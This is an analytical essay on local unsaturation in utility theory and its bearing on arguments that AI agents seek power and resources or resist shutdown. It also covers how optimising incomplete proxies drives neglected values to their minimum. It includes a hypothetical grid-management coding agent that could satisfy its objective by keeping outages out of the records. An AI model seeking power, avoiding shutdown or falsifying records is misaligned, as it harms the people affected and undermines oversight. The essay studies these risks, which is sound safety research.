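| Coins it already has | Utility | Chance of ruin at which it refuses any prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.950 | 5% |
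| 5 | 0.993 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 1 in 22,000 |

The tenant is much bolder if she judges gambles by the expected value of w − 0.75. With ten coins she has a utility of 9.25, and with none she has −1. She would stake all ten on a coin toss that paid 21 if she won, because the expected utility is 9.625. She would accept any chance of ruin short of certainty if the prize were large enough.

Both agents always want more. But once the bounded agent has ten coins, it behaves almost like the hermit whenever getting more would risk what it already has.

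### What it costs to acquire resources

Indirect utility compares two budgets regardless of how the agent gets from one to the other. A person may refuse an hour of overtime and still pick up a coin from the pavement. If free time is one of the goods she cares about, overtime only trades free time for other goods, while the coin enlarges her budget.

Something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of becoming a billionaire. The money might help Gallow pursue many ends, but Gallow is unlikely to try for it, because the time it would take is worth more and the attempt would probably fail.

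How much an agent acquires depends on both the effort required and the shape of its utility function. Suppose the effort of getting each coin reduces the bounded agent's utility by 0.01 units. It stops at about 4.6 coins, when the next small amount would add no more utility than the effort takes away. If the effort per coin falls to a tenth of that, it stops at 6.9 coins, and each further tenfold reduction adds only another 2.3. The tenant gains a full unit of utility from every coin after the first half-coin. If the effort per coin takes away less than one unit and never increases, she keeps acquiring coins indefinitely.

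Some people have suggested that costs will hardly matter to a very capable machine. Gallow objects that this assumes something about the machine's desires, because a cost is something the agent does not want. The objection is right about costs such as boredom or guilt. But many costs are physical, such as the energy needed to build a power station, and a more capable agent may find ways to reduce these regardless of what it wants.

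Getting more resources can also harm other people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, remarks that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. His preferences can still be locally unsaturated, because he would be glad to have more money if he could get it without giving up those other things.

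### When the resource is itself a bad

An agent may also dislike having resources. Suppose the tenant is uncomfortable being rich, so that an income of w coins lowers her utility by w²/20. Her indirect utility is then w − 0.75 − w²/20, which reaches its maximum of 4.25 at ten coins and falls to −0.75 at twenty.

Her preferences over heat, other things and income are still locally unsaturated, because at any given income she would like more of the other things. But she can't buy more of them without a larger income. The earlier proof fails because a larger budget now changes the outcome as well as letting her buy more. If she could refuse coins without penalty, an offer of more than ten would neither help nor harm her.

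This may be common where the resource is power over others. Thorstad thinks most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing, regardless of their chances of success. Gallow points out that even having more options can have drawbacks. Choosing takes longer, which is why people sometimes prefer a curated list, and those with fewer options may resent the person who has more.

### Whether most goals make resources useful

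Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have asked whether we should expect a machine to seek resources even when we don't know its goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits Omohundro and Bostrom with the idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that some means are useful for so many ends that we should expect many intelligent agents to pursue them. Bostrom's stock example is a machine that wants only to make paperclips. It could use more metal, energy and computing power, and it might take them from people without any ill will.

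*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gave an early mathematical model of this argument. In the model, the universe is made up of regions, and at each step the agent divides its resources among them. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Its actions change the region's state and may use up or produce resources. The agent assigns a utility to each region's final state and chooses the plan with the highest total.

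Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it borrows and at some point yields extra ones. For instance, an agent that builds solar panels uses energy at first and later gets back more than it used. Suppose the agent does not care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there uses only resources that one of the agent's best plans leaves unused. They prove that the agent then has a best plan that extracts resources from the region, because additional resources do it no harm. If those resources would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan extracts resources from the region.

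They extend this to an agent that does care about the region. Such an agent will still extract resources if the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to its utility.

Their example is a universe of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, and can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it does not care about one region, which has four bits. If the other regions contain at least four 0s, every best plan burns at least three of those four bits.

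But suppose only one bit elsewhere is a 0 and every other bit the agent cares about is already a 1. The agent burns one of the four bits and uses the energy to change that 0 to a 1. It is now satiated, and burning the other three bits would make no difference to it.

The result therefore depends on whether the agent can still reach something better, and does not require more of every good to be better. An agent that wanted exactly two 1s in one region and as many as possible in another would also burn bits for energy. (Local unsaturation itself cannot hold in this model, which has only finitely many states, for the same reason that it fails when goods are indivisible.)

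Satiation does not protect the neglected region either. A satiated agent has no reason to burn the last three bits or to spare them. It might burn them if it thought it might need the energy later, or leave them alone if burning them took any effort.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that nobody should be surprised if a machine that cares nothing for humanity treats it badly. He compares this to how he treats coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds every morning. The difficult case is an agent that does care about humanity. The outcome then depends on how much weight the agent gives to the region where people live, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not show that this weight would be low. If designers made it high, the agent would move resources into the region.

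Thorstad also suggests bounded utility as a way to make an agent resist harmful trade-offs. For example, once the bounded agent has ten coins, no amount of further resources can raise its utility by as much as 0.00005. If harming a region would lower its utility by 0.00005, it would leave the region alone, whatever it could extract there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that abundant energy elsewhere is no reason to expect a machine to leave us alone, since it could take that energy and ours as well. A square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, so anyone who disagrees would have to show that collecting it takes more effort than it is worth. This argument is strong if each additional joule is worth about as much to the machine as the last, but much weaker for an agent with bounded utility, which may soon find that more energy is hardly worth any sacrifice.

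### When extra options always help

Gaining options without giving anything up never hurts an agent that cares only about the final outcome, because it can still choose what it would have chosen before. But the new options may not help it either. Suppose the tenant has ten coins, and a coupon lets her choose three units of heat and nine units of other things, which would normally cost twelve. This bundle would give her a utility of 5, and she can already get 9.25 with her ten coins, so the coupon is worthless to her. An eleventh coin, however, would raise her utility to 10.25.

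The coin always helps because it lets her buy every bundle close to the one she would have chosen without it, and local unsaturation guarantees that at least one of these is better. The coupon adds only a single distant bundle, which may be worse. An extra option never hurts, but local unsaturation guarantees an improvement only when the option extends her budget to include every bundle near her original choice.

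Tarsney proves similar results about power, which he defines as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. He represents ignorance about the agent's goals by giving it a random utility function, subject to three conditions. Swapping any two outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, every set of utility functions of positive size has positive probability, and the agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally.

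Suppose one position offers the agent every lottery that another does, and more. Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely to choose the position with the larger set, but not certain to. For example, the smaller set may let it bring about outcome A or B, and the larger set A, B or C. If no two outcomes tie, there is a one-in-three chance that the agent likes C best, in which case it strictly prefers the larger set. Otherwise it is indifferent, and Tarsney assumes that it chooses at random. It therefore chooses the larger set with probability 2/3.

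The agent is almost certain to choose the larger set if that set extends the smaller one in every direction. Suppose its only lottery gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each, and more power would let it move up to 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. If its utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, it would move 0.1 from C to A, raising its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6. Any agent that does not value all three equally would gain from some such change.

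The argument is the same as for a larger budget. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others is satiated only when it is certain to get its favourite, even if its goal is limited, just like the student with chances of a place at each school. The hermit is satiated if seven coins guarantee him his candles and loaves.

Tarsney adds that an agent in this situation would accept some risk of a bad outcome to get more power, but the result guarantees this only if the risk is small enough. For the bounded agent with ten coins, that means a chance of ruin below 1 in 22,000.

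Tarsney also notes that most real choices close off some options while opening others, so neither set of options contains the other, which limits how often his results apply. He proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what such agents are likely to choose. In one of his examples, an agent facing four outcomes can have the power either to eliminate one, leaving the other three equally likely, or to raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster does best to eliminate it, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6, while an agent that cares about only one prize does best to raise its probability, for 1/2 instead of 1/3.

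This matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most agents would find such power attractive unless they could already expect to do very well without it, or seeking it had very large drawbacks.

His results also rest on the assumption that power is not itself a bad. He acknowledges that if the agent might dislike seeking power, we can no longer be certain it will choose more power. But he suggests that if we know nothing about its goals, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so it may still be more likely than not to choose more.

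### Random desires and real resources

Gallow also supposes that an agent's desires are random, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow's imaginary superintelligence, Sia, may care about how she gets an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For example, she might prefer to calculate the digits of π without interruption, even if stopping to collect resources would let her calculate more of them.

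Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. But resources usually matter because of later choices, and Gallow finds a bias in choices that affect later ones. Suppose a small budget would buy Sia only item a, while a large one would buy her a, b or c. If she cares only about the item, the large budget is never worse, and it is better if a is not her favourite, which has probability 2/3. If she also cares which budget bought the item, there are four outcomes to compare. If her desire for each comes from the same distribution, she prefers the large budget with probability 3/4 and the small one with probability 1/4.

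The large budget is still the better bet, but we can now say only that it usually helps, not that it never hurts. Local unsaturation cannot restore the stronger claim, because Sia now regards getting *a* with a large budget as a different outcome from getting it with a small one.

Gallow accepts that Sia is more likely to choose acts that lead to more choices later on, but denies that this is a bias towards resources or survival. Suppose she can play Russian roulette up to three times, or take a safe option that ends the game. She has four plans: take the safe option at once, after one round, after two rounds, or never. If she is equally likely to adopt each plan, there is a 75% chance that she starts by playing roulette, since three of the four plans start that way.

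This example shows that more choices are not the same as more resources. But it has little bearing on a larger budget, which keeps every old bundle available and adds new ones without any risk of death. The argument for resource-seeking is also stronger if the agent cares mainly about outcomes. People who build a machine to cure cancer will probably try to make it care about the cure, and they have little reason to make it care as much about its electricity bill. Gallow concedes that training may make a machine's desires less random than they are in this model.

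Gallow also says that defining power as the costless ability to achieve one's ends makes it useful merely by definition, just as costless birthday candles are useful. Tarsney replies that even simple results can be informative. They imply that an agent may accept costs or risks to gain power, and they help explain why survival and information would be useful for so many goals.

### How much an agent would sacrifice for power

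Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims. The first is that certain things, such as money and power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that many agents are likely to pursue those things. The third is that many agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence needs the third claim, and Thorstad argues that the argument's defenders have mostly supported the first two.

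Local unsaturation supports the first claim, for resources that the agent can spend on whatever it wants. The second claim also depends on what the agent must give up to acquire them. The third requires the agent to value further resources more than everything it would destroy to get them, and an agent that always wants more need not value them that highly.

One argument Thorstad examines is a theorem by Turner and colleagues (2021). They show that, for most ways of rearranging an agent's rewards among the possible states of the world, the agent does better by keeping more options open. Shutdown leaves only one option, so under most of these rearrangements the agent would avoid it.

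Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real agents by rearranging their rewards. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, for example. Swapping the values he gives to these two outcomes would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Similarly, a machine that learns its values from well-chosen training may be unlikely to end up with most of the values that are mathematically possible.

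He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearranged agents would choose to enter it. The danger is easy to avoid if real agents would do the same. But if they would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, then counting options is a poor guide to what they will do. Local unsaturation avoids this difficulty because it requires one of the new options to be better, however many there are.

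These objections weaken the argument that a catastrophe is likely, but they do not show that it is unlikely. Thorstad's evidence that a machine would weigh human interests properly is also limited. He asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise the moral objection when asked directly, but a system working towards a goal might still act differently. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent machine would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

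## Which assumption drives an incomplete objective to extremes

An agent may also seek resources on someone else's behalf. People build machines to serve them but can seldom write down everything they care about. The machine therefore optimises a proxy, an objective that stands in for the true utility of the person it acts for. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) illustrates the problem with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his wish made no exception for food.

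Under certain conditions, a machine that keeps optimising an incomplete proxy provably makes the person worse off eventually, with no limit to the loss. The model used to prove this makes three separate assumptions of strict monotonicity, about the person's utility, the proxy and the use of resources. The proofs do not need all three.

### The model

A state of the world is a list of L attributes, all of which the human cares about. It plays the same role as a bundle. The human's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.

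A state s is feasible if every attribute is at or above its minimum and C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Increasing any attribute therefore uses up more of a shared resource.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and they call the others unmentioned. The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes. From a given starting state, the robot changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value or grows without limit. They assume nothing else about the robot's route.

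### A recommendation system with four attributes

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system chooses what people see online. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D), and her true utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy, A + B.

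The system begins with a random or chronological ranking, which has high diversity and well-being. Suppose it starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses the whole 100 and has a true utility of 16. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero. The table shows one possible route, where A always equals B and C always equals D.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
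| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer's utility rises at first and reaches its highest possible value at (5, 5, 5, 5). After that, each increase in the proxy lowers her utility. The last step in the table raises the proxy by only 0.14 and lowers her utility by 1.86.

If she weights two attributes equally, the final utility is the same whichever two she includes. With three attributes it would be 17.3, which is higher than the starting utility. Whether she ends up better off also depends on where the system starts. If the first ranking had been (1, 1, 5, 5), with a utility of 12, even the proxy A + B would have produced an improvement.

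### Why unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if the robot settles on a state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum in that state. To prove this, suppose that the robot has settled on a state with the highest feasible proxy value, but some unmentioned attribute k is above its minimum.

1. The robot can reduce k slightly without changing the proxy, because the proxy does not depend on k.
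2. Since the constraint function is strictly increasing, this reduction frees some of the shared resource.
3. Since the constraint function is continuous, the robot can use what it has freed to increase some attribute in the proxy by a small amount.
4. Since the proxy is strictly increasing, its value rises. But it was already at its highest feasible value, which is a contradiction.

These steps do not use the human's utility. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, which examines when maximising a proxy is harmful, Neth (2026) points out that the theorem needs only the proxy to be strictly increasing. The assumption about true utility, which Neth reads as the idea that we want more of each attribute, other things being equal, can therefore be dropped. The theorem then also covers a proxy that the human does not value for itself. For example, someone who cares only about x might tell a machine to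 maximise y because the two have usually risen together. If x and y compete for the same resource, the machine will drive x to its minimum and the correlation will disappear.

Neth keeps Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption that the proxy is strictly monotone, but local unsaturation is enough. Neither paper states this weaker version, whose proof differs only in the last two steps. The freed resource leaves room for every sufficiently small change to the attributes in the proxy, up or down. If the proxy is locally unsaturated over those attributes, at least one of these changes raises its value, which gives the same contradiction.

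This argument is essentially Border's proof that a locally unsaturated consumer spends her whole budget. Resources tied up in an attribute that the robot's objective omits correspond to the consumer's unspent money.

Suppose the designer worries that too much advertising will drive users away, so she replaces the proxy with

B − (A − 3)²

Advertising above three units is now a bad for the system, just as heat became a bad for the tenant. The system ends at about A = 2.85 and B = 9.58, with C and D at zero. The designer's utility is 12.4, lower than the 14.1 she gets from the proxy A + B. Limiting advertising freed much of the shared resource, but the system used it all for engagement and none for diversity or well-being.

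### When the loss has no limit

Losing all of the unmentioned attributes may not be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves note that it may not even be suboptimal. Their Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss can be as large as one likes. For every level of utility u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. This set ignores the minimums of the attributes. Roughly, the condition requires that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u.

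According to the theorem, if this condition holds, optimising a proxy of the kind described ends with a utility of u or less whenever the minimum of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. This is true for every level u, every such proxy and every unmentioned attribute. Conversely, if it is true for all of them, the condition holds.

Neth gives a simple case with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), each with a minimum of zero. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The table shows what happens if beauty can fall below zero.

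| Minimum beauty | Final happiness | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Happiness can never reach 4.33, however much beauty the robot destroys. But each reduction in beauty allows a tiny increase in happiness, so the robot keeps reducing beauty until it reaches its minimum.

The proof that compactness leads to unlimited loss begins with the feasible states whose utility is at least u. By compactness, one of these states has the highest proxy value, and attribute k never falls below a certain quantity in any of them. If the minimum of k is lower than that quantity, the robot can cut k further and use the freed resource to raise the proxy. The highest proxy values are therefore available only in states with utility below u, and the robot eventually reaches such a state.

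The proof of this half of the theorem uses the same cut and improvement as the proof of Theorem 1, so the proxy again only needs to be locally unsaturated. The proof's only assumption about the human's utility is the compactness condition.

| Function | Assumption in the paper | What Theorem 1 needs | What unlimited loss needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human utility | Continuous, strictly increasing | Nothing | Compactness |
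| Proxy | Continuous, strictly increasing | Continuous, locally unsaturated | Continuous, locally unsaturated |
| Constraint | Continuous, strictly increasing | Continuous, strictly increasing in unmentioned attributes | Continuous, strictly increasing in the attribute that the robot cuts |

Compactness restricts what the human can want. Reducing an attribute never breaks the constraint, so the set can be bounded only if reducing an attribute far enough lowers the human's utility below any given level. No attribute can therefore be a bad at every quantity, though it can become a bad when there is too much of it.

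The tenant's utility is y − (x − 1)², where x is heat and y is everything else, and it satisfies the condition under Neth's constraint. A robot that maximised only y would cut her heat to its minimum. The penalty for missing her ideal quantity of heat would be 1 if the minimum is 0, and 36 if it is −5. The coffee drinker with an ideal bundle also satisfies the condition, because her utility falls without limit as she moves away from her ideal. The theorem therefore applies to people who can have enough of everything, as well as to people who always want more.

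The other half of the theorem is that if compactness fails, some proxy and some route avoid unlimited loss. Here the proof does rely on the human's utility, because it takes the best state for each quantity of one attribute and assumes that this state uses up the shared resource. It also uses the Tietze extension theorem to extend a proxy from a sequence of states to all states, but that theorem guarantees only a continuous extension, not an increasing one. This half therefore needs a further argument.

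Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler test for compactness. They define an attribute's sensitivity as its marginal utility divided by the amount of the shared resource that one more unit uses. The test applies when utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and when each additional unit uses at least some fixed positive amount of the resource. Compactness then holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and approaches zero as its quantity increases. A sensitivity that never rises and approaches zero can't be negative, so this test excludes attributes that become bads, although compactness itself allows them.

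### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because a high minimum can prevent the harm. In the example with happiness and beauty, compactness holds wherever the robot starts, but a robot that starts at (2, 2) raises true utility from 4 to 4.25, while one that starts at (3, 3) lowers it from 6 to 4.25.

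The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks states in the same order, and maximising happiness leads to the same final state, but compactness fails. For example, the set of states with a utility of at least −1 now includes every feasible state and is unbounded.

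The first objection is right, because the theorem describes what would happen if minimums were low, and they may not be. A small change to the condition would answer the second: requiring compactness only at utility levels that some state reaches. Neth's bounded function then passes, because the set of states at each of those levels was already compact under x + y. The same proof then shows that, for any state, however bad, optimisation will end no better than that state if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This version depends only on how the human ranks states, whereas the original also depends on the utility numbers assigned to them.

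Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires every feasible state that is best for the human to have at least one unmentioned attribute above its minimum. By Theorem 1, a robot that optimises the proxy then can't end in a best state. Actual Balance requires some unmentioned attribute to start above its minimum, and the starting state to be better for the human than every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum. The robot must then leave the human worse off than she was at the start.

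Neth's example is an academic department that maximises its number of publications. Research may improve at first, but the department eventually floods journals with variations of the same paper. If the significance of the papers falls to its minimum, no number of publications can make up for it.

Neither condition assumes that more of every attribute is better, so the weaker version of Theorem 1 extends both conclusions to locally unsaturated proxies. However, Actual Balance is stricter than necessary. It fails in the recommendation example even though the designer's utility falls from 16 to 14.1, because she would have a utility of 17.3 with diversity at zero and the other three attributes equal. The same is true if well-being is the attribute at zero. Under Theorem 1, all the unmentioned attributes fall to their minimums together, so the starting state only needs to be better than every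 state in which all of them are at their minimums. The best such state in the example has a utility of 14.1.

These results concern where the robot ends up, not how long it takes to get there. Neth accepts that a proxy may do good in the short run, and that predicting when it will start to do harm would require stronger assumptions about the robot's route.

### When losing an attribute helps

Suppose the fourth attribute in the recommendation example is outrage instead of well-being. Outrage takes up users' attention, and the designer dislikes it, so her true utility is A + B + C − D. At (1, 1, 7, 7) her utility is only 2. Optimizing the proxy A + B still drives C and D to zero, but this raises her utility to 14.1. She loses seven units of diversity, but she also loses seven units of outrage, even though the proxy does not include outrage.

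If an attribute is good only up to a point, cutting it to zero can leave the designer better or worse off. Suppose her utility falls by the square of the distance between the actual quantity of diversity and her ideal quantity. If her ideal is three units, a system that cuts diversity from seven units to zero reduces this penalty from 16 to 9. If her ideal is four, the same cut increases the penalty from 9 to 16. In both cases, the system passes her ideal quantity and continues to zero.

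Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude these accidental benefits by assuming that the human always wants more of every attribute. If we replace outrage with calm, defined as 10 − D, the designer's utility does increase with all four attributes. But the constraint function no longer does, as their model requires, because more calm uses less of users' attention. A bad that uses up the shared resource therefore doesn't fit their model under either description.

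Relying on such benefits would be unwise. A designer who knew that outrage was crowding out everything else would probably include it in the objective. She is more likely to overlook attributes that are already satisfactory.

### Changing the proxy before it does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the robot could keep the unmentioned attributes constant. If the proxy values the remaining attributes as the human does, any gain in the proxy would then be a gain for her. In the recommendation example, however, this restriction removes all the benefit, because fixing C and D at 7 uses 98 of the available 100, and A = B = 1 is already the best use of the remaining 2.

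Their other suggestion is to let the human revise the proxy at regular intervals. She should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those that currently give her the most utility for the resources they use. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the sensitivity of A and B is 0.5 and that of C and D is about 0.07, so A + B is a good first proxy. If the robot does not destroy resources and changes the world slowly enough, every small gain in this proxy is also a gain for her. On the route in the table, the sensitivities become equal at (5, 5, 5, 5), and she should stop the robot there.

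The two ideas together also provably lead to the best feasible state. At each interval, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps the others constant.

Neth objects that this requires the human to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and people use proxies because they can't do that. A more modest approach is to stop the robot whenever things start to get worse. The human then only needs to tell whether things are getting better or worse, but the harm may be delayed or have some other cause. The robot must also let the human switch it off.

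### Proxies that include everything but weigh it wrongly

Completing the list of attributes does not solve the problem either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study "tradeoff proxies", which depend on the same attributes as human utility and are strictly increasing in all of them, but may trade one for another at different rates. In one example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some tradeoff proxies lead it to serve as many meals as possible with no regard for satisfaction.

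Their main result on these proxies uses the Pareto frontier of the feasible set. This consists of the states from which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. (Earlier, Pareto efficiency concerned trade-offs between people, whereas here it concerns trade-offs between attributes.) Suppose the feasible set is bounded. Theorem 6.1 says that some tradeoff proxy is certain to bring human utility down to a level η or lower, in the limit of unlimited optimising power, if and only if the frontier contains a state with a utility of η or less. (If the feasible set lacks some of its own edges, the frontier includes points on them that the agent can only approach.)

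One direction follows because a state that maximises a strictly increasing proxy must be on the frontier. If another feasible state had more of one attribute and no less of the others, the proxy would be higher there. A proxy that is certain to bring utility down to η must therefore have its maximum at a frontier state with utility of η or less.

For the other direction, Cross and colleagues take any state on the frontier and construct a proxy that only this state maximizes within the feasible set. No feasible state has at least as much of every attribute as the chosen state and more of some, so they can fit a surface between the feasible set and the states that do, touching the feasible set only at the chosen state. No point on the surface has more of one attribute than another point without having less of some other attribute, so the surface can be an indifference surface of a strictly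 increasing function.

In the recommendation example, the frontier consists of all the states that use the full 100. The worst of these for the designer are those that put everything into one attribute, such as (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10. A proxy that includes all four attributes but gives advertising a hundred times the weight of each of the others,

100A + B + C + D

leads to about (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with a utility of 10.3. This is worse for her than the proxy A + B, which omits two attributes altogether.

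Maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights never leads exactly to (10, 0, 0, 0), because adding the first tiny amount of another attribute reduces advertising by almost nothing. Maximizing the proxy A + (B² + C² + D²)/100 does lead there, even though this proxy also increases with every attribute when quantities are non-negative.

Theorem 6.1 also limits the harm. A strictly increasing proxy can't bring the designer's utility below 10 in this example, although the feasible set includes the state (0, 0, 0, 0). Cross and colleagues show that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the very worst feasible state only if the feasible set has an unusual shape. It must contain a state that is not comparable with any other, meaning that every other state has more of some things and less of others. They stress that they have proved only that such proxies exist, and their model does not estimate how likely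 training is to produce one.

### The boundary and the Pareto frontier

Strict monotonicity leads the robot to the Pareto frontier. Local unsaturation guarantees only that the robot ends up somewhere on the boundary of the feasible set, just as an agent's best attainable bundle must lie at some limit on supply.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the constraint function is strictly increasing, so once a state uses up the shared resource, no attribute can increase unless another decreases. Optimizing the proxy B − (A − 3)² still leads to this frontier, at about (2.85, 9.58, 0, 0), even though the proxy is not monotone. The system would prefer a little more advertising there, but only if this didn't reduce engagement.

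One of the two assumptions can hold without the other when attributes have separate limits. Suppose the designer cares only about advertising and engagement, and each can take any value from 0 to 10, regardless of the other. The frontier is the single state (10, 10). Maximizing any strictly increasing proxy leads there, as does maximizing the designer's own utility, so wrong weights do no harm. Cross and colleagues call feasible sets like this "sturdy", though they consider them unnatural.

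The proxy B − (A − 3)² leads instead to (3, 10). This state is on the boundary, because engagement has reached its limit, but seven units of advertising revenue are still available. If the designer's true utility is A + B, she gets 13 instead of 20. So a proxy in which a good becomes a bad can waste something the designer wants, even when she could have it without giving up anything else.

Separate limits also remove the incentive to cut unmentioned attributes. If diversity and well-being do not compete with advertising and engagement, cutting diversity and well-being frees nothing that the system can use, and step 2 in the proof of Theorem 1 fails. The push to extremes therefore comes from combining a proxy that always rises with more of the attributes it mentions and a resource that all attributes must share. A shared resource is plausible for attributes that all need energy, money or people's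 attention, but less plausible for attributes such as honesty, which may take few resources to preserve.

### A proxy that the agent can satisfy completely

Now suppose the designer wants exactly three units each of advertising and engagement, and gives the system the proxy

−(A − 3)² − (B − 3)²

This proxy has its highest value, zero, whenever A and B are both 3. These levels use only 18 of the available 100, so maximizing the proxy no longer requires taking everything from diversity and well-being. The system could end at (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4), where the designer's utility is 18.8, or at (3, 3, 0, 0), where it is 6. The system is indifferent between these two states and all the states between them.

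The first outcome is better for the designer than the outcome under any of the earlier proxies, and the second is worse than all of them. The proxy does not determine which she gets. Like the satiated agent with bits left over, the system has no reason to protect C and D if a convenient way of reaching A = B = 3 destroys them. Adding a satiation point to the proxy therefore removes the push to extremes, but it does not protect what the proxy leaves out.

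Models that do not divide the world into attributes have the same weakness. Cross and colleagues also consider an agent that controls two switches on a railway with two trains. Both trains can go straight, either train can turn alone, or both can turn and crash. The human values these four states at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. Suppose the agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. The agent is then fully satisfied once the trains crash, although it is wrong about only one of the four states.

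In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say it is unclear whether dangerous scenarios such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. Their model does not assume that more is better. It has a set of possible outcomes, each with a true reward, and the agent maximises a proxy reward that contains limited information about the true one. They assume that the proxy always has a highest-ranked outcome, so an agent that could guarantee that outcome could not increase its proxy reward any further.

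Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which almost any such proxy leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what she values. In the cases they consider, most possible outcomes are nearly worthless to her, and a capable agent can reach outcomes that an incompetent one can't. For example, a robot that moves at random will probably fall over, while a superintelligent robot with a random objective may rearrange the world to satisfy it. They conclude that, with a fixed objective of this kind, avoiding catastrophe requires limiting the agent's capabilities, and they show that the right limit also produces valuable outcomes.

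One of their examples is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective is based on the number of outages and whether its code passes simulation tests. The number of outages can't fall below zero, so this objective can be fully satisfied. But the agent could satisfy it either by running the grid well or by keeping outages out of the records.

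## Objectives with a point of enough, and how they fare in tests

A locally unsaturated agent always gains from a larger budget. A designer who wants a machine to stop acquiring resources might therefore give it an objective that violates local unsaturation, like the recommendation system's proxy, which could be fully satisfied.

### Targets, set points and satisficing

Suppose an owner needs 100 paperclips and has a machine that can make any number. The owner could give it a target, an objective whose value stops rising beyond a certain level. For example, its utility could be the smaller of 100 and the number of paperclips.

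Another option is a set point, where having too few or too many units lowers utility, as in the function −(x − 100)². Researchers call such objectives homeostatic, after the way a body regulates its temperature.

The owner could also build a satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Satisficing is a rule for choosing, not a kind of utility function, so a satisficer's utility could still be the number of paperclips.

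| Paperclips | Utility with a target | Utility with a set point | Satisficer with a threshold of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | −100 | Rejects |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | Accepts |
| 110 | 100 | −100 | Accepts |
| 1,000 | 100 | −810,000 | Accepts |

If we treat paperclips as divisible, the target violates local unsaturation at every quantity from 100 upwards, and the set point violates it only at 100. The satisficer's preferences need not violate it at all, because its point of enough is part of its rule for choosing. With free disposal, a set point has the same effect as a target.

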